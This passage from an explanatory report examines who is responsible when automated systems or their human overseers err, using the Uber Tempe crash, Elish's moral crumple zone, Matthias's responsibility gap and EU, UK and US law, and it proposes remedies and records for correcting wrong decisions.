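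This redesign would not have prevented the incidents in the autumn of 2025 that Waymo traced to its software, because by Waymo's account the software drove on without requesting human help. To test the new question, Waymo could show agents recordings of stopped buses, some with their signals on and some with them off, using the old screen for half of the agents and the new one for the rest. It should then count the wrongful releases and needless waits, and time each answer.

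## Assigning responsibility and putting the decision right

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the employee at the wheel, was supposed to take over if the software failed. Both Vasquez and the software failed, but prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

### Six seconds in Tempe

The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's own data and cameras.

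| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her |
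| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle again, now fully in the car's path, and recognises an emergency |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

The sensors reported no fault, so this was a machine error made from good input. Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was walking steadily across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When it finally recognised the emergency, it held back the brakes for a second, a delay Uber had added to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could avoid the crash altogether, not to make a crash less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

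The alert came too late to help Vasquez, but her job was to watch the road. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. A rough calculation supports this. At 44 miles per hour, the car covered about 65 feet a second. The police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g there, which would have stopped it in about 70 feet. If an operator took 1.5 seconds to react, the car would have travelled another 97 feet. She could therefore have stopped in time if she had noticed Herzberg about 2.6 seconds before the impact. Herzberg appears on the car's video only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same hour could see much further than the video suggests.

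Vasquez's phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said that it was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. In either case she was not watching the road, which the NTSB named as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency as contributing causes. Automation complacency is the loss of attention that sets in when a machine usually works. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera that faced the operator in each car.

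In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The office reviewed the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had previously worked with Uber. Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. The criminal law did not hold Uber accountable, but the company settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019), so Chiodo and colleagues go too far when they write that the law did not hold Uber accountable in any way.

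### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the Uber crash as an example of how people assign blame when a person and a machine share control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation.

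The rules for approving a machine can produce this result without anyone intending it. Elish describes how US regulators certify an aircraft autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Psychologists have known for decades that people are bad at taking over suddenly, but the certification does not cover how the pilot and autopilot interact. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, after its automation handed control to the pilots and they mishandled the plane. Under the certification standard, only the pilots could be counted as having failed.

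Elish also gives an example where the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way of knowing, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. By the time the accidents became widely known, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She concludes that operators are most at risk of unfair blame right after a highly publicised accident, and when they could see that something was wrong but were in a poor position to correct it.

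Elish's "moral crumple zone" describes blame that someone does not deserve, so it only partly fits the Uber case. Vasquez had the brake, the steering wheel and probably enough time to avoid the crash, and she bore some of the responsibility. But the NTSB also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so other operators alone in a car for hours would have been likely to lapse too, and Uber was in a position to know that. The criminal case fits Elish's description because only Vasquez was charged, while the NTSB's report does not, because it also examined Uber and the state of Arizona. The concept gives investigators a reason to keep looking after they find an operator's mistake, but it cannot determine how much of the blame the operator deserves.

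### The responsibility gap

Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed, whereas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, worries that there may be nobody who can rightly be held responsible. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer controls how it builds a machine. It passes control to the operator by supplying a manual that describes what the machine will do, so that the operator can predict the results of using it. The manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, and otherwise the operator is.

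A machine that keeps learning after its sale breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The operator could not have predicted it either. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

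Other philosophers reject this conclusion. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the gap exists. Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that responsibility is abundant, with many people answerable for the same harm. Königs accepts that gaps can occur but does not think they are a problem. Champagne calls this position a novel compromise but questions it.

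Matthias narrows the gap in his own footnotes, where he allows that the lift company might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Even if nobody can predict what a machine will do, someone decided to put it where its mistakes could hurt people, and that person could have tested it, limited it or kept it out. His argument also does not apply to most of the errors described so far. Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions because of how engineers had designed it, and officials chose Robodebt's averaging, so neither fault came from anything the software learned in use.

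The responsibility gap looks larger than it is when people use "responsible" to mean several things at once. Whether someone deserves blame depends on what they knew and could control. But an organisation can owe an explanation, a repair or compensation even if nobody deserves blame, just as an employer pays for an injury caused by a machine that nobody knew was faulty. A person wrongly refused a benefit usually needs the money and an explanation more than someone to blame, and EU law mostly assigns those duties to organisations.

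### What EU law requires

Two EU laws matter most here. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever an organisation processes personal data. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for hiring, credit and public benefits. The Act distinguishes the provider, which builds the system, from the deployer, which uses it.

| Provision | When the machine erred on good input | When the overseer erred |
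|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 5 | The organisation must process data fairly and accurately, and be able to prove it | The same duty applies, because the overseer acts for the organisation |
| GDPR, Article 22 | People can demand human review of a permitted automated decision that seriously affects them | A rubber stamp does not count as human involvement, but a careful mistake does |
| GDPR, Article 35 | The organisation must assess high risks before it starts | The assessment should describe the human safeguard, but no rule expressly requires a test of the overseer |
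| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider must build the system so that people can detect faults and stop it | The provider must help overseers stay aware of automation bias |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer must monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the provider if it poses a serious risk | The deployer must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority to do the job |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some companies must assess the risks to people's rights before use | The assessment must describe the human oversight |
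| AI Act, Article 86 | An affected person can ask the deployer what role the system played and for the main elements of the decision | The answer may reveal that a person, not the system, determined the result |

Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right but works as a general ban on fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may still make them if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents or a law allows it. The person can then ask for a human review, give their side and contest the decision. Under official guidelines, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and looks at more than the software's output.

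Article 22 treats the overseer's two kinds of error differently. If an officer approves every refusal without reading it, the decisions are in effect automated and may be unlawful for that reason alone. But an officer who studies a file, distrusts a correct approval and refuses an eligible claimant has complied with Article 22. That claimant has to rely on other law, such as the benefit rules themselves or a ban on discrimination. Article 14 of the AI Act similarly mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion.

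An organisation usually cannot escape liability by blaming the overseer. In *GP v juris* (2024), a German lawyer kept receiving advertising after he had objected to it, and the company that sent it said an employee had not followed instructions. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was not enough to excuse the company from paying compensation under the GDPR, though the lawyer still had to prove he had suffered damage. The same reasoning should apply when an overseer ignores a bank's instructions to check each file.

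The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. Until then, people in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR.

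### Rulings on scores and explanations

Under the SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, a credit score counts as a decision when a lender relies heavily on it, so an applicant can demand an explanation from the agency that produced the score. This matters because the lender may not know how the agency calculated it.

The Court of Justice decided what such an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of which of her personal data the credit agency had used and how, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the agency claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

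The court suggested that the agency could show her how different data would have changed the result. This helps an investigator because it is the same as changing one fact and rerunning the case. If an applicant learns that living two streets away would have raised her score by 80 points, she has evidence of a machine error that she could never have found from her accurate data alone. However, Levitina points out that a person usually cannot compare the decision with those about other people, so the applicant may not be able to tell whether hers was consistent.

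She may also never learn that software was involved. Levitina warns that an organisation can add a human reviewer, claim that Article 22 no longer applies and tell people nothing about the system. The AI Act should reduce this problem, because deployers will have to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. But a system can fall outside the high-risk category if it does not "materially" influence the decision, and Levitina considers that test subjective enough to encourage evasion.

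### Paying for a defective product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The directive expressly covers software and AI, and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant still has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

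The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. If a driverless car hit someone in the EU because of a fault like Uber's, the victim or her family could claim compensation under it, but a tenant could not if faulty software refused her help with the rent.

The directive does not directly cover an overseer's mistake, because the mistake is not a defect in a product, but it can cover the cause. A screen that hides a warning, or instructions that would mislead any user, can make the product defective. If a defect and an overseer's carelessness together injure someone, the overseer's share of the blame does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The victim may also have a claim against the overseer's employer under national law, but will usually have to prove fault. The directive treats some digital services as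 parts of a product, but it is less clear whether a court would include the answers that human remote agents, such as Waymo's, give to queries from a car.

In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI. The rules on fault therefore still vary between EU countries for harm that an overseer alone causes.

### Where the UK and the US differ

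The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may use software alone to make most decisions that seriously affect people if it tells them, lets them respond and offers a human review. A stricter rule remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. This shifts the emphasis from a human check before the decision to a review afterwards, which helps only people who know to ask for it. British courts can consider the EU court's recent rulings but do not have to follow them.

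Britain has also passed a law that partly addresses the moral crumple zone. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an approved self-driving car behaves while it is driving itself. A licensed company is responsible for the driving instead. The person loses this protection if they do not take over within a set time after the car signals them to. The Act would not have protected someone in Vasquez's position, because her car was a test vehicle and her job was to supervise it constantly.

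The US has no general federal law on automated decisions. A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, and people can dispute wrong information in their credit files. Someone with an accurate file but a wrong score has much less to dispute. Public bodies have stronger duties, because the Constitution generally entitles people to notice and a hearing before the state cuts off their benefits.

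California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, come closer than the GDPR to testing the overseer. A business can avoid the rules by having a person decide, but that person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

### Assessing the overseer

Levitina argues that the system is closely scrutinized under EU law, but the person who is supposed to correct it hardly is. The GDPR requires meaningful human involvement but sets no standard for its quality. The AI Act requires competent and trained overseers but does not explicitly require deployers to check whether they perform well in practice, so she fears that the requirement may be only a formality.

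Levitina proposes using the impact assessments that Articles 35 and 27 already require. An organisation would use them to assess its overseers as well as its software, since both produce the final decision. The assessment would include detailed job descriptions, standards for competence, knowledge and moral character, and regular reviews of how well overseers decide. Overseers would have to be able to explain their overrides, and the organisation would protect those who report faults. It would also tell affected people how much of the decision a person had made. Levitina acknowledges that this costs money and that many organisations will do only what the law requires.

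Her diagnosis is convincing, because an untested safeguard may be making decisions worse. Such an assessment could measure the correction rate and the wrongful override rate, but scoring individual overseers takes a lot of data. To estimate one overseer's correction rate to within 10 percentage points when it is around 40%, an organisation needs about 92 known machine errors (1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.1²). At a machine error rate of 5%, that overseer would have to review about 1,840 ordinary cases to encounter that many. Most organisations would do better to assess whole teams, or to plant test cases over a year.

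"Moral character" is the weakest part of the proposal. Nobody has a reliable test for it, and managers who try to assess it may blame people for problems caused by the design of the job. An assessment in Tempe that covered only Vasquez's training and attitude would have missed the decision to leave her alone in the car. To protect anyone, an impact assessment has to record the overseer's workload, screen and real power as well as their ability.

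### More involvement and less certainty about blame

Chiodo and colleagues would change the overseer's role instead. They argue that the law is written for a person who approves or chooses at the end, when the software has finished and its reasoning may be impossible to see. They want "meaningful" oversight to require the repeated exchange they prefer. They suggest that in the SCHUFA case, more questions during the assessment might have stopped bank staff from simply following the score.

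Chiodo and colleagues call the trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable. If an officer makes one choice at the end, anyone can see what the officer contributed. If the officer answers 20 questions along the way, people reading the record can learn much more about how the decision came about, but it is harder for them to tell which answer, or which of the software's steps, caused the mistake.

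Good records can make the trade-off less severe than has been suggested. Suppose an officer answers five yes-or-no questions and the software then wrongly refuses a claim. If the software always asks the same questions and gives the same output for the same answers, an investigator can run all 32 combinations. If changing only the third answer turns the refusal into an approval, the investigator should examine that answer. This method fails when the software chooses each question based on the previous answer, because a different answer would have led to questions the officer never saw. It also cannot identify a single cause when two wrong answers would each have been enough to cause the refusal.

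For such cases, Chiodo and colleagues look to English law on mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Workers had often breathed asbestos at several employers, and nobody could prove which exposure had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords let them claim from each employer in proportion to the exposure. Within months, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a worker could recover full compensation from any one responsible employer, which could then claim a share from the others. Parliament's version would suit automated decisions better. A person harmed by a system could claim from the deployer, which knows who built the software and who oversaw it, and the companies could settle their shares afterwards.

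### How jurors judge people who follow or reject AI

In the US, juries decide many negligence claims, so jurors' opinions affect which choices overseers can safely make. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which a doctor received advice from an AI system and the patient came to harm. The AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more leniently than one who rejected it. They showed no similar leniency toward a doctor who rejected advice to give unusual treatment and gave the standard treatment instead.

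In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked participants to judge a radiologist who was being sued for overlooking a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, compared with about 73% when an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, which was not clearly different from the result without AI. Participants blamed the radiologist less for disagreeing with the AI when they learned how often its alarms were false.

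These results give doctors a legal reason to follow an alarm they believe is mistaken. Following it may lead to an unnecessary scan, which rarely ends in court, while ignoring it may lead to a lawsuit they are more likely to lose. A hospital that wants its doctors to use their own judgement should record the system's false alarm rate and the doctor's reasons at the time, since both could matter to a jury. However, the participants read only short summaries, while real jurors hear experts, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case for hours.

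Real jurors can also divide the blame. In August 2025 a Miami jury found a driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a crash that killed a young woman. The Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance was on, and the driver was looking for his dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment, and Tesla said it would appeal. The crash resembled the one in Tempe, but this time a court also held the company that built the system responsible.

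### Putting a machine's error right

Deciding who is to blame can take years, as it did for Vasquez, and people with a wrong decision should not have to wait for the answer. After a confirmed machine error, the organisation should:

1. stop the software from making more decisions of the affected kind, and preserve the faulty version
2. find every case that meets the conditions for the fault, including cases in which nobody complained
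3. tell the people affected what went wrong, and suspend any debt or penalty
4. decide each case again with corrected software or by hand, using the facts as they stood on the original date
5. restore what each person lost, including later losses such as bank charges or an eviction
6. check a random sample of the new decisions, and of the cases that the search left out.

The organisation should reopen the cases itself and not wait for appeals. Many people will have missed the deadline for appealing because they had no reason to suspect the software. The organisation should not make them prove their losses with old payslips if it holds the information or can get it. The long delays over Robodebt and Horizon are also a reason to pay undisputed amounts immediately and settle the rest later.

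In some cases, an overseer will have corrected the output at the time. These cases still need checking, because the overseer may have replaced one wrong decision with another, but they can be checked last. In other cases, the error will have helped someone. A claimant whom the software overpaid did nothing wrong and has probably spent the money. Unless the law requires the organisation to recover it, the organisation has good reason to correct only future payments.

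### Putting an overseer's error right

Correcting an overseer's error starts with the case in which it was made. A different person should decide that case afresh, without seeing the software's output or the first overseer's answer, since either could bias the new decision towards the old one. The reviewer should determine separately what the right decision was on the original facts and what the claimant is owed now, since her circumstances may have changed.

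The organisation then samples the same overseer's other decisions. Suppose an officer who wrongly approved a refusal approved 2,000 refusals that year. Reviewers check 100 of them at random and find that eight were wrong, compared with a rate of 3% for colleagues with similar cases. An officer with the usual error rate would have eight or more mistakes in such a sample only about once in 90 times, so the difference is probably real. If the 8% rate holds for the rest, about 160 of the 2,000 people were wrongly refused, and the organisation should review all 2,000 refusals.

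If the officer's rate matches that of colleagues, the organisation has found either a problem with the job or an ordinary mistake. At a rate of 3%, about 60 of this officer's 2,000 refusals are still wrong, and so is a similar share of everyone else's. The organisation should then extend the sample to the whole team and change the workload, the screen or the instructions. The sample should include overrides as well as acceptances, because an officer who overlooks machine errors may also be overturning sound outputs.

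Sometimes one case needs both procedures. Suppose software wrongly refuses a claim and an officer approves the refusal without reading the file. The same fault may have affected people in other offices, and the officer may have failed people in other ways, so the software needs correcting and the officer needs retraining.

### Records for both remedies

Neither remedy works if the organisation cannot reconstruct what happened.

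| Record | Use after a machine error | Use after an overseer's error |
|---|---|---|
| Facts as the software read them, with dates | Rules out bad input and allows a replay | Gives the new decision-maker the original facts |
| Software version, settings and output | Reproduces the fault and identifies other cases | Shows whether the overseer accepted or changed an adequate output |
| What the overseer saw and could open | Shows whether anyone had a chance to catch the fault | Separates a careless mistake from a misleading screen |
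| The overseer's identity, answer, reason and time taken | Identifies cases that someone corrected | Identifies the decisions to sample |
| Caseload and instructions that day | Shows whether checking was realistic | Shows whether the fault lies with the person or the job |
| Final decision, letter and later payments | Shows whom to contact and what they lost | Shows the same for the sampled cases |

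The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for many of these cases. DEWR's unlawful cancellations ran for more than two years, and Horizon's victims needed records from more than a decade earlier. But the GDPR forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it. An organisation can comply with both laws by keeping the full record until the deadline for challenging the decision has passed, and extending that period for every affected case as soon as it suspects a fault.
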